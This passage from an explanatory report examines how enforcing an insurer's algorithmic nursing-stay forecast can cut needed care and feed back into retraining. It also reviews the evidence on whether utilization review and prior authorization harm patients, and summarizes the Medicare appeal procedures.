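If the insurer stops paying at 16.6 days and everyone still there goes home, the 39% or so of patients who needed longer lose about 10 days each, which averages 3.8 days per patient across the whole group. The forecast's errors cancel out because some patients need less than 16.6 days and others need more, but the days lost under the cap aren't offset, because a patient who recovers in 9 days can't pass the other 7.6 to someone else.

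The average stay under a cap is the expected value of whichever is smaller, the patient's need *X* or the cap *c*. For a lognormal distribution it is:

E[min(*X*, *c*)] = *m* · Φ((ln *c* − μ − σ²) / σ) + *c* · [1 − Φ((ln *c* − μ) / σ)]

Here *m* is the average need (16.6), μ is the logarithm of the median (ln 14, or 2.64), σ is 0.584, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The first term counts the days of patients who leave before the cap, and the second counts the days of patients who reach it. With the cap at 16.6, each term is 6.4, so the average stay falls to 12.8 days.

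### A sharper forecast

Better software would use more details about each patient and leave less uncertainty. Suppose the standard deviation of the logarithm of days needed falls to 0.3 and the average stays at 16.6 days. Eight in ten patients would then need between about 11 and 23 days, compared with about 7 to 30 before.

With the better forecast, capping stays at the forecast takes away an average of 2.0 days per patient, roughly half as much as before. But the share of patients who need more than the forecast rises to 44%, because with fewer very long stays, the average moves closer to the median, which half of patients exceed. Patients who are cut off lose less than before, about 4.5 days each. This is an improvement, but the loss disappears only if the forecast is exactly right for every patient.

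Reporting a single number also hides how uncertain the forecast is. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give a hypothetical case in which an AI tool correctly picks acid reflux as the most likely cause of a patient's chest pain, with a probability of 52%. A patient who has reflux faces a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. This patient's risk is 5.6%, because the pain might instead come from a heart attack or a torn aorta. An insurer whose rule uses only the leading diagnosis would refuse to pay for a scan.

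### Retraining on shortened stays

Companies usually retrain forecasting software on recent records. If the insurer in the example does this after enforcing the cap, the average stay in the new records is 12.8 days, which becomes the next forecast. The table shows five rounds of this for the original group, which has a standard deviation of 0.584, with the patients' needs held constant.

| Round | Forecast used as the cap (days) | Patients who need more | Average recorded stay (days) | Average days lost per patient |
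|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 | 39% | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 56% | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 66% | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 72% | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 77% | 8.6 | 8.0 |

The forecast keeps falling because the average stay is below the cap as long as anyone leaves early. The fall slows, but the forecast never settles at a value above zero. The sharper forecast also falls, but more slowly, from 16.6 to 14.6 and then 13.6.

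Partial enforcement has a much milder effect. If the insurer caps a random half of the patients and lets the others stay as long as they need, the forecast drops to 14.7 days, then 14.3, and settles near 14.2, which is still 2.4 days below the average need. The capped patients lose 4.9 days on average.

The fall also depends on the software forecasting an average. Software that forecast the median would start at 14 days and stay there, since shortening the longest stays doesn't move the median. It would still end half the patients' stays early, by about ten days each. The forecast also couldn't rise if later patients were sicker, because no capped stay would exceed 14 days.

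None of this is evidence that naviHealth's forecasts fell in this way. The closest well-studied case comes from airlines, which use past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to hold back for passengers who will pay full fare. Some of those passengers will buy a cheap ticket if they can get one. When the airline releases more cheap seats, full-fare sales drop, so it holds back fewer seats for the next flight.

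*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) gives conditions under which the number of reserved seats converges, often downward. In its example of a 100-seat plane, the best number to reserve was 95. The airline's model was wrong about how customers behave, and the airline would have reserved 70 seats if it had never updated the model. Updating it with sales from each flight drove the number down to its worst possible value, so the airline would have done better to ignore the new data.

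Shops can have a similar problem when they sell out of a product and mistake low sales for low demand. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulates this and finds that stock levels deteriorate after each shortage. It calls the result unrealistic, because any real inventory manager would correct the forecast by hand. A case manager who extends a stay past the predicted date makes the same kind of correction, but under naviHealth's goals, that counted against the case manager.

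### What the records leave out

Records of capped stays are censored data, which means they show how much care a patient was allowed, not how much the patient needed. If coverage ends on day 17, the file shows a 17-day stay whether the patient was ready to go home or needed another month. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) describes the same problem in inventory planning, where sales equal the smaller of demand and stock and so don't show how far demand exceeded stock.

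Statisticians can correct for some censoring. The method in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014) works if the records mark which observations a limit cut short and the limit is unrelated to need among people with the same recorded details. But if every patient with Ruth's details leaves by day 17, no correction can recover what happens on day 25.

When an insurer refuses admission altogether, there is no stay to record. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant, so nobody can check a prediction about someone who stayed in jail. The paper offers a partial solution that uses the differences between judges. Lenient judges release more people, and researchers can use the additional outcomes to test whether an algorithm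 would have chosen better than a stricter judge.

Medical researchers have called a version of this problem verification bias since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if only some patients go on to have the definitive test.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses the example of loan officers to explain a newer result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. If a lender randomly gives AI advice on some applications and not others, it can measure how much the advice improves the officers' decisions. This assumes that repayment depends only on whether the borrower gets the loan, not on who decided or what happened to other applicants. The lender can only put bounds on how well the AI would do alone, because the officers refused some applicants the AI would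 have accepted, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

In utilization review, the equivalent of those applicants is the group of patients whom reviewers refused but software would have admitted. In its 2019 test, CVS counted every such patient as the software's mistake. Bair (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that the same error could occur on a larger scale if review systems learn what to pay for now from "what got paid before."

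### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a general theory of retraining loops. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to a 1928 work on economic forecasting.

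Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives back the same model. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the penalty for errors is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, curved enough that there is always one clear best forecast) and if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. The sensitivity of the outcomes, ε, must be less than γ/β, where γ measures the curvature of the penalty and β its smoothness. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. In one of their counterexamples, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

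In the nursing-home example, with the usual squared-error penalty, γ/β equals 1, so the condition requires that lowering the forecast by a day shorten recorded stays by clearly less than a day on average. If the insurer caps half the patients, each day cut from the forecast shortens the average stay by at most half a day, and the theorem guarantees that the forecast will converge. If the insurer caps everyone and the cap is already low, each further day cut shortens the average stay by almost a full day. This is the borderline case, and the theorem no longer guarantees convergence. The forecast still converges in this example, but to zero days, the only stable value.

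A forecast of zero days would also be perfectly accurate, since an insurer that pays for no days would record none. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under somewhat stronger conditions, stable models have close to the lowest possible error once their own effects are included. But low prediction error doesn't help patients if the insurer achieves it by cutting their care.

Later researchers have mostly tried to make stability easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) calls the original conditions severe limits, but notes that without them a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. It proves that algorithms with low regret, which do almost as well over time as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight, can achieve a form of stability whatever the response to the predictions. This would help an insurer that wanted steady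 forecasts, but it wouldn't show whether those forecasts were too low.

### Accurate forecasts that cause harm

A model can do this kind of harm without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves the therapy for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse prospects, so they lose the therapy, even though their tumors respond better to radiation. They then die sooner, which makes the model look better at predicting who will survive.

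The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about the patient. Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterward they treat only patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never makes anyone worse off, the model then ranks patients by outcome at least as well as before, however accurate it was to begin with. So if doctors used to treat everyone, patients can lose a treatment that would have helped them without the model's ranking getting any worse.

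A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. The same paper shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration once doctors start using it.

The theorem does not apply to the nursing-home example, because length of stay is a number of days rather than a yes-or-no outcome. But enforcement makes that forecast look more accurate too. Before the cap, the forecast of 16.6 days misses the actual stay by 7.6 days on average. Once the insurer enforces it, nobody stays longer than predicted, and the average miss falls to 3.8 days, even though the software has not changed. The remaining misses are all patients who left before the predicted date, so the forecast now appears too long,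 and a diligent analyst would lower it.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop with illustrative figures. A model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital doesn't offer a form of life support to anyone below 10%. Patients like this one die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%.

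A good model can also look inaccurate when people act on its predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports simulations in which clinicians treat patients whom a model flags as high-risk and prevent some of the bad outcomes. The model's accuracy scores drop sharply because fewer of the predicted events occur, even though its predictions are no worse. So an insurer can't use accuracy after deployment as a safety test without also knowing what the forecast changed.

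Enforcing a forecast can make it harder to check, even when the forecast is correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from "operative" ones, which only change how the outcome comes about. If Ruth would have been ready to leave on day 17, ending her coverage that day does her no harm. But the insurer can't use her stay to check the forecast, because losing coverage would have sent her home that day whether she was ready or not.

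### Goodhart's law

These loops can occur even when nobody is judged against the forecast. Once staff are judged against it, Goodhart's law also applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A stay that ends close to the predicted date is modest evidence that the patient recovered as expected, provided nobody is trying to make the dates match. It is much weaker evidence when a case manager's job depends on the match, because ending coverage also produces a match and is easier than speeding up a recovery.

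Goodhart's law has exceptions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes mathematical work on what happens when someone selects increasingly hard for high scores on an imperfect measure of a goal. In that work, pursuing the measure remains useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. If extreme errors are more common, pursuing it can become useless or harmful. Earlier proofs assumed that the goal and the error were independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and still found a case, with occasional very large errors, in which pushing harder makes things worse. These results concern choosing options by score, so they apply only loosely to nurses and therapists.

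naviHealth's target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, which sounds gentler than a cap on each one. If needs vary as they do in the example, it isn't gentle. Give a case manager 27 patients, let each stay exactly as long as necessary, and the total will exceed the forecast by more than 1% over four times in ten. The sharper forecast barely improves those odds. A case manager who did everything right would often miss the goal by bad luck.

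### If past stays were too long

The example assumes that the first set of records showed what patients needed. Insurers have reason to doubt that, since fee-for-service pays providers more for longer stays. Bair worries about training on payment history but also accepts that prior authorization can curb low-value care when insurers use it well.

Suppose every stay in the original records was 30% longer than necessary. The true average need would then be 12.8 days, and the first retrained forecast, which seemed too low before, would be exactly right. The original cap of 16.6 days would also do less harm than it seemed to. Of the 3.8 days it cuts from the average patient's stay, about 2.0 would be padding, but the other 1.8 would be needed care, because 23% of patients would still need more than 16.6 days. Later rounds of retraining could still push the forecast well below 12.8 days.

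The recorded stays are identical in both versions of the story, so researchers cannot tell from those stays alone which version is true. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that biases in recorded outcomes are "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data." Researchers can sometimes make progress by comparing the records with other health outcomes or running an experiment.

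If many patients leave on day 20, they may have been well enough to go sooner, as Tom Scully thought, or they may have been unable to afford the daily charge that starts on day 21. An insurer would have to find out how they did at home to tell which.

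## What the evidence shows about patient outcomes

Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that utilization review reduces the care it targets. They know much less about what happens to the patients, mainly because insurance claims record what a plan paid for, not how well patients recovered. Most studies didn't measure patient outcomes. Among those that did, a few found harm and several large ones found none.

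### Early studies of hospital use

The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) found little rigorous evidence that was publicly available. Most of the reports its committee collected were review companies' marketing material, which usually compared a client's hospital use before and after the client signed up. At one food and chemical company, hospital days fell from 579 to 389 per 1,000 people in two years.

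Hospital use was falling almost everywhere in the 1980s, partly because surgeons were moving operations out of the hospital. At Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts, hospital days fell 24% between 1983 and 1985 for members under review and 12% for members without it. A before-and-after comparison of the reviewed members alone would have made the effect of review look about twice as large as the comparison between the two groups suggests.

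Paul Feldstein, Thomas Wickizer and colleagues used a better method, comparing employers that bought utilization review with employers that didn't. They analyzed one insurer's claims from 1984 to 1986 and adjusted for differences in workers, benefits and local markets. They estimated that review cut admissions by 13%, inpatient days by 11% and total medical spending by 6%.

Utilization review mostly lowered spending once, after which spending grew about as fast as before. At 10% annual growth, spending would return to its earlier level about eight months after a 6% cut. Only groups that had used a lot of hospital care beforehand saved a significant amount. Employers also chose whether to buy review, so the buyers may have differed from other employers in ways that claims data don't record.

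Some care may also have moved elsewhere. When Blue Cross of Greater Philadelphia introduced review at its contracted hospitals, inpatient days at those hospitals fell 23% in two years. Inpatient days rose 28% at hospitals without contracts, which were mostly psychiatric and rehabilitation facilities.

In *Strategies for utilisation management of hospital services*, Doshmangir, Khabiri and colleagues (2022) reviewed 64 studies from several countries and concluded that review before admission reduced elective admissions and that concurrent review shortened hospital stays. All 23 studies that evaluated costs reported savings, which may be partly because hospitals chose to publish favorable results. The review only included studies that measured use of care, so it provides little evidence about patients' health.

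### Randomized studies

*Effect of Utilization Review in a Fee-for-Service Health Insurance Plan* (Rosenberg, Allen and colleagues, 1995) reports the most direct test of review. For eight months, 3,702 people had real reviews and 3,743 had sham reviews, in which every request was automatically approved. Real review reduced the number of procedures that required a second opinion. It made no significant difference to hospital admissions, length of stay or insurance payments, and the researchers didn't measure patients' health.

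Because the control group received sham reviews, doctors in both groups had to ask for approval, and they presumably couldn't tell which patients were getting real reviews. If the prospect of review discouraged requests, it would have done so in both groups. The trial therefore measured only the added effect of the reviewers' decisions, which may be why Feldstein and colleagues found larger effects when they compared review with no review.

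The RAND Health Insurance Experiment tested a whole system of managed care by randomly assigning people in Seattle to free care from either an HMO or a fee-for-service doctor of their choice. *A Controlled Trial of the Effect of a Prepaid Group Practice* (1984) reported that people at the HMO had about 40% fewer hospital admissions than the fee-for-service group and roughly as many office visits.

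A later RAND analysis compared the health of 1,673 participants aged 14 to 61. People who were healthy and not poor at the start did no worse at the HMO. People who started out sick and had higher incomes had lower cholesterol at the HMO than with free fee-for-service care, and they rated their general health higher. Those who started out sick and had low incomes spent more days in bed at the HMO and had more serious symptoms. Their estimated risk of dying was also higher than that of similar people in fee-for-service plans that charged patients part of the cost.

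The low-income group was small, and the experiment covered a single, well-established HMO. The HMO's doctors practiced differently in many ways, so utilization review may have had little to do with the results. Nobody in the analysis was close to Ruth's age. Still, the study was randomized, and one vulnerable group did worse even though average outcomes looked fine.

In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) studied prior authorization for prescription drugs. Medicare assigns many low-income members to a randomly chosen drug plan if they don't pick one, and 91% of those in the study stayed in their assigned plan. Plans differ in which drugs they restrict. The economists could therefore compare people in the same region and year whose plans covered the same drug, some with prior authorization and some without.

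Prior authorization cut use of a restricted drug by 26.9%. About half of the people it deterred took a related drug, and the other half took nothing. Across all drugs, the restrictions saved about $96 per member per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. The economists assumed that each request cost $22.48, of which $18.53 fell on the medical practice, so most of the $10 is physicians' costs. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a guide to the evidence for policymakers, incorrectly says that the $10 leaves those costs out.

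It is much less clear whether the patients lost anything important. The economists used other people's responses to drug prices to estimate what patients would have paid for the drugs they went without. If prior authorization deterred the people who valued the drugs least, the loss was about $56 per member per year, well below the net savings of $86. If it deterred people at random, the loss was about $207.

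The estimates for health are too imprecise for this study to be cited as evidence that prior authorization is safe or that it kills people. The economists compared requiring prior authorization for every drug a person already took with requiring it for none of them. Their best estimate was that deaths fell by 3.1%, but the plausible range ran from a 20.1% fall to a 13.8% rise. A 13.8% rise would mean roughly three extra deaths a year for every thousand people.

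### When a rule changed

Medicare's 1983 switch to fixed payments gave hospitals a reason to discharge patients sooner. RAND researchers examined the records of 14,012 Medicare patients with one of five conditions, including hip fracture, from before and after the change. Stays became 24% shorter. After the researchers adjusted for how sick patients were on admission, the share who died within 180 days changed little, from 29.6% to 29.0%.

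The same project found that, among patients who went home, the share who left in an unstable condition rose from 10% to 15%. Across all discharges, 16% of unstable patients died within 90 days, compared with 10% of stable ones. Hospital care was improving over the same years, which could have hidden some harm from early discharge. The researchers also had no comparison group that kept the old payment system.

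Medicare's prior authorization for ambulance rides is the best example of review that saved a lot of money with little sign of harm. Some patients take scheduled, nonemergency ambulance rides several times a week, often to dialysis, and many of these rides didn't meet Medicare's rules. Medicare required prior authorization in some states before others. AcademyHealth reports that, in a study of 1.7 million people, spending on the rides fell 77% in those states relative to similar states. Total Medicare spending per person fell 2.4%.

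AcademyHealth also says the study detected no worsening in access or health, which is slightly too generous. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* reports that scheduled dialysis fell by about 1% and unscheduled dialysis rose by about 19%. Some patients had probably missed a session because they couldn't get there. Hospitalizations didn't rise, but the researchers thought the increase in unscheduled dialysis worth monitoring.

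Prior authorization looks worse when it interrupts a treatment that is already working. AcademyHealth describes a study by Kyle and Keating of Medicare patients who were stable on oral cancer drugs when their plan imposed a new prior authorization requirement. Compared with similar patients in other plans, they got their next refill about ten days later and had seven times the odds of stopping the drug within four months. The study used pharmacy claims rather than doctors' memories, but the claims don't show how many patients got sicker as a result.

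### Nursing stays in Medicare Advantage

The evidence closest to Ruth's case compares Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare, which does far less review. The two groups are hard to compare, mainly because people choose which one to join. Healthier people may join private plans, and members who become seriously ill often switch back to traditional Medicare.

Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* by using the growth of Medicare Advantage from 32% of Medicare members in 2015 to 46% in 2021. They looked for 2021 Medicare Advantage members who resembled people still in traditional Medicare in 2015 and who had probably joined because private plans were expanding. They compared how outcomes changed for this group and for similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare.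 The analysis covered about 3.5 million hospitalizations and followed patients for up to 100 days after discharge.

| Outcome | Level among people who stayed in traditional Medicare, 2015 | Estimated difference with Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average nursing-facility stay | 35.5 days | 6.3 days shorter |
| Readmitted to a hospital | 24.5% | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Died | 10.8% | 0.3 points lower |
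| Improved in daily activities during a nursing stay | 18.7% | 2.7 points higher |
| Days spent outside hospitals and nursing facilities | 82.1 | 1.9 more |

Patients in Medicare Advantage got less nursing care and did no worse on any of these measures. If the estimates are right, many stays in traditional Medicare were longer than necessary.

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because about 16% of the patients went to a nursing facility, and cutting 6.3 days from each of their stays would by itself add about one day outside an institution to the average. The matching was also imperfect. The share of people whose incomes were low enough to also qualify for Medicaid fell from 44% in 2015 to 21% in 2021 in the Medicare Advantage group, and from 20% to 12% in the comparison group. The researchers adjusted for this and other recorded differences, which shrank the gap in readmissions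 from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5. Accounting for unrecorded differences could shrink it further.

The researchers also excluded patients who had been in a hospital or nursing facility in the previous 100 days, or whose hospital stay lasted more than 30 days. They warn that the findings may not apply to patients with high needs, who are the most likely to stay longer than forecast. They had no measure of how much work fell on relatives when a patient came home a week earlier.

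An older study looked at one insurer that covered about a fifth of Medicare Advantage members. *Post-SNF Outcomes and Cost Comparison* (2021) compares 56,228 of its members with 67,859 people in traditional Medicare, all of whom entered a nursing facility in 2015 or 2016. The insurer's members stayed 19 days on average, compared with 30 for those in traditional Medicare. After adjustment, their odds of going into a hospital in the six months after leaving the facility were 22% lower, and they spent about a week longer at home.

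This study left out patients who died or entered hospice within 30 days of leaving the nursing facility, a group that could easily include people sent home far too early. The researchers checked the excluded patients and found a lower death rate among the insurer's members, which is reassuring. But those members were younger, with a median age of 77 rather than 81. They had also spent two days longer in the hospital first, so some of their recovery may have happened there.

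Longer hospital stays could also mean that patients were waiting for approval. AJMC (2025), a managed care journal's news service, reports a study that found hospital stays lengthened more after the pandemic for Medicare Advantage members than for others, especially for patients on their way to a nursing facility. The researchers estimated 1.8 million additional hospital days in 2022. The article attributes the longer stays to both a shortage of nursing-home beds and administrative barriers, so review accounts for only part of the increase. An insurer that pays hospitals a fixed sum per admission may not pay for the extra days.

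Other researchers avoided the problem that patients choose their own plans by studying people near their 65th birthday, when many Americans move from commercial insurance to Medicare. *Spending On Postacute Care After Hospitalization In Commercial Insurance And Medicare* (2019) reports higher spending on post-acute care under Medicare and no difference in readmissions. People tend to recover better at 65 than at 80, so the result may not apply to Ruth.

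Brian McGarry of the University of Rochester and colleagues studied patients who leave nursing facilities on day 20, just before Medicare's daily charge begins. They found that going home a week earlier made no difference to rehospitalization by day 28 for 98% of these patients, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes. One of the researchers thought about 10% of nursing-facility patients could safely go home a week sooner. This supports Tom Scully's suspicion that many patients stayed 20 days because the rules allowed it.

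The finding leaves open the possibility that early discharge harms some patients. The extra week may have mattered for 2% of patients, and a patient can struggle badly at home without going back to the hospital. About 30% of the people discharged on day 20 received no further services. Rachel Werner, Norma Coe and colleagues also studied this charge, and a post about their study from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, is subtitled "Length of stay linked to readmissions." The effect of a shorter stay probably depends a good deal on which patients leave early and what help they have at home.

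### Studies that looked for harm

Thomas Wickizer and Daniel Lessler published one of the few studies of what happened after reviewers cut individual patients' hospital stays. They compared the days doctors requested for psychiatric inpatients with the days reviewers approved. The more days reviewers cut, the more likely the patient was to be readmitted within 60 days.

This is better evidence about individual decisions than any comparison of whole insurance plans, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Doctors probably requested longer stays for their most troubled patients, which left reviewers with more days to cut, and those patients were more likely to relapse anyway. Psychiatric stays also differ from recovery after a broken hip because doctors agree less about when a psychiatric patient is ready to leave.

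Most of the other studies that report harm concern prior authorization. Murphy and colleagues systematically reviewed 25 of them in *Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025), which appeared in the *American Journal of Medicine* in January 2026. The studies linked authorization requirements to worsening disease, preventable hospitalization, longer hospital stays and shorter disease-free survival.

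Johns Hopkins Medicine's *A Call for 'Radical Collaboration'* (2026) gives more detail about the review, which Johns Hopkins researchers led. Eleven of the studies covered psychiatric illness or addiction and linked prior authorization to interrupted treatment and more relapses. In cancer care, delays of one to three weeks were associated with worse disease control and lower survival.

Murphy and colleagues looked for evidence of harm, so their review can't show how often prior authorization does no harm or prevents unnecessary treatment. Many of the results are also correlations. For example, doctors may need more time to plan treatment for complicated cancers, and patients with complicated cancers die sooner whether or not an insurer delays their care. Murphy and colleagues write that a small number of retrospective studies "do not adequately quantify the harm."

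People who quote the review do not always repeat that caution. In their July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cited the review as saying that delays are "associated with measurable patient harm." The quotation is accurate, but the letter was about nursing-facility admissions, and the review's abstract lists oncology, cardiology, behavioral health and pediatrics as its main fields.

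Other specialties report similar problems. Pharmacy Times (2026) describes a review in *JAMA Neurology* which found that prior authorization delayed neurological treatment and triggered relapses. But removing a requirement doesn't always change prescribing much. One study found that prescriptions of buprenorphine for opioid addiction rose after state Medicaid programs dropped prior authorization, but a larger study of 23 states found no substantial overall change.

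Surveys produce the most alarming numbers. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 29% of physicians said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event. *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage* reports that leaders of home health agencies said it affected patients' access and how agencies deliver care. Physicians and agency leaders see things that claims data miss, but they also have strong feelings about the paperwork. A survey can establish that harm occurs, but not how often, or whether the patient would have done better without prior authorization.

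### Why the findings differ

The findings disagree partly because the reviewers were judging different kinds of care. AcademyHealth points out that the ambulance study and the Medicare drug study both involved narrow targets and cheap substitutes. Skin substitutes, which are expensive wound coverings, are a similar case. Traditional Medicare, with little review, spent about $250 million on them in 2019 and more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage plans spent about 93% less on clinically similar patients, who probably lost little as a result. Denying a refill of a cancer drug that is keeping someone stable is much more likely to cause harm.

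Averages can also hide the patients who need more than the norm. Suppose 1,000 people leave a nursing facility earlier than they used to, and 250 of them would have gone back to the hospital under the old rules. For 100 of the 1,000, the new date is too early, and their readmission rate rises from 25% to 40%, which adds 15 readmissions. The other 900 didn't need the extra days and benefit slightly from avoiding infections and falls in the facility. If their rate drops from 25% to 22%, that removes 27. A study of the whole group would find 12 fewer readmissions and conclude that shorter stays were better for patients. (All of these numbers are invented.)

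That conclusion would be correct on average, but it would not help the 15 people, and an insurer could do better for everyone by finding out who they were. Few of the large studies report results separately for patients who stayed past the usual date. The RAND experiment did report separate results for poor and sick participants, and it found harm in that group.

Researchers rarely follow patients after reviewers refuse them care. If Ruth's insurer stops paying and she hires a nurse herself, the insurer may have no record of the nurse. It would have her later hospital bills, but a study would have to link them to the refusal, and most plans' refusals aren't in public data. Murphy and colleagues propose national quality measures that would use claims to track patients after delays and denials.

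Even a perfect record of refusals would miss patients whose doctors never requested approval. AcademyHealth considers these missing requests the largest way that prior authorization reduces care. The Medicare drug study allows a rough estimate of their number. For every 100 people who would fill a prescription if it were unrestricted, about 73 fill it under prior authorization. If insurers reject 4% of requests, as the economists assumed, then requests were made for about 76 of the 100 people, 3 were refused, and the other 24 never had a request. Even at a rejection rate of 15%, the highest the economists considered, about half of the drop would come from people for whom no request was made.

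A high approval rate is hard to interpret because it leaves out patients for whom no request was made. *Cost containment by peer prior authorization program for second line treatment* describes an Israeli health plan that required patients with retinal disease to try a cheaper drug before a more expensive one. Of about 18,000 patients on the cheaper drug, 5,642 asked to switch, and the plan eventually approved 95% of them. Most of the patients who didn't ask were probably doing well enough, but some may have had doctors who didn't want to fill in the form.

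Deterrence also affects nursing stays. If a facility learns that an insurer nearly always stops paying around the forecast date, it may stop requesting more time and plan discharges for that date. The insurer's records would then show short stays and no denials, and a researcher comparing approved requests with refused ones would leave these patients out.

### The effect of the forecast itself

No published study isolates the effect of an algorithmic forecast on patients' health. Comparisons of Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare come closest. Roy and colleagues didn't have details of the individual plans, so they couldn't separate members whose stays naviHealth managed from everyone else. They say it is unclear which of the plans' methods shortened the stays. Candidates include prior authorization, patient charges, and smaller networks of nursing facilities.

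Comparing plans that use nH Predict with plans that don't would help, but it wouldn't isolate the forecast's effect, because naviHealth's clients also got its case managers, physician reviewers and performance goals. Members of those plans might do badly because the forecast was poor or because managers enforced a decent forecast too strictly, and they might do well because case managers arranged good care at home.

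An insurer could find out in a fairly simple trial by showing the forecast to a random half of its case managers and hiding it from the rest, without judging either group against it. Researchers would follow every patient for at least 90 days, including those whose coverage ended early, and record deaths, readmissions and whether patients could dress, wash and climb stairs. A second trial could add the performance goal. Neither trial requires new statistical methods, since the loan-officer experiments D'Amour describes work in much the same way.

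The largest study now under way may not show whether patients do better or worse when the reviewer has an algorithm's advice. In January 2026 the Medicare agency began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states, with licensed clinicians making any decision to deny. The test, called WISeR, has comparison states and a six-year evaluation, which makes it more rigorous than almost anything insurers have published about their own programs. But it covers only selected services, such as skin substitutes. And because traditional Medicare required very little prior authorization before, the evaluation will mostly compare AI-assisted review with no review.

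## Appeals and external review

A patient whose insurer refuses care can appeal to the insurer and then, usually, to an outside reviewer, but few do. Most patients who appeal a refusal of nursing care win. Insurers' refusals may be mostly wrong, as critics often conclude from these wins, but the appeal figures can't establish that.

### Internal appeal and outside review

Suppose Ruth's plan had refused to let her into the nursing facility in the first place. She or her doctor could file an internal appeal, asking the plan to have a different physician reconsider. The plan would normally have 30 days to answer. If her doctor said waiting could seriously harm her health or recovery, the plan would have to expedite the appeal and answer within 72 hours.

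If the plan still refused, it would have to forward the case to an independent reviewer even if nobody asked it to, according to the *MA appeal chart*, a summary of the rules for medical practices. Any further appeal would be up to Ruth. She would have 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, provided enough money was at stake ($180 in 2022), and could then go to the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court. These later steps take too long for someone waiting in a hospital bed, so they mostly settle who pays for care the patient has already had.

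People with employer or individual insurance have fewer steps. They generally get 180 days to file an internal appeal and four months after losing it to request external review. The outside reviewer has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an urgent case, and the decision binds the insurer. But the insurer doesn't forward the case automatically, so a patient who gives up after the internal appeal never gets an independent review.

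### Two days' notice

Medicare has a separate, faster appeals process for patients whose coverage is about to end during a nursing stay. If Ruth's coverage ends on day 17, the facility must give her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage by day 15. According to Medicare's page on *Fast appeals*, she then has until noon on day 16, the day before coverage ends, to contact a Quality Improvement Organization. This is an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare, and she can go to it without first appealing to her plan.

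The plan has until the close of business that day to send its records and a detailed explanation. The reviewer asks Ruth why she thinks her care should continue, and must decide by the close of business on the day after it has the information it needs, probably day 17. The regulation, reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, puts the burden of proof on the plan, which has to show that ending coverage is correct.

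The plan pays up to the date on the notice whether Ruth wins or loses. If she wins, it keeps paying. If she loses, she owes for every day after that date, including any she spent waiting for the decision. When everyone meets the deadlines, that is only about one day, but Sullivan's bill for 18 extra days came to about $578 a day. According to the counseling site Medicare Interactive, the facility can't bill her until the reviewer decides. The plan pays for any further delay it causes by sending its records late.

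Hospital patients get better terms than nursing-home patients, who take a financial risk by staying to hear the result of an appeal. A hospital patient who appeals in time and loses owes only the usual share of the cost until noon on the day after the decision.

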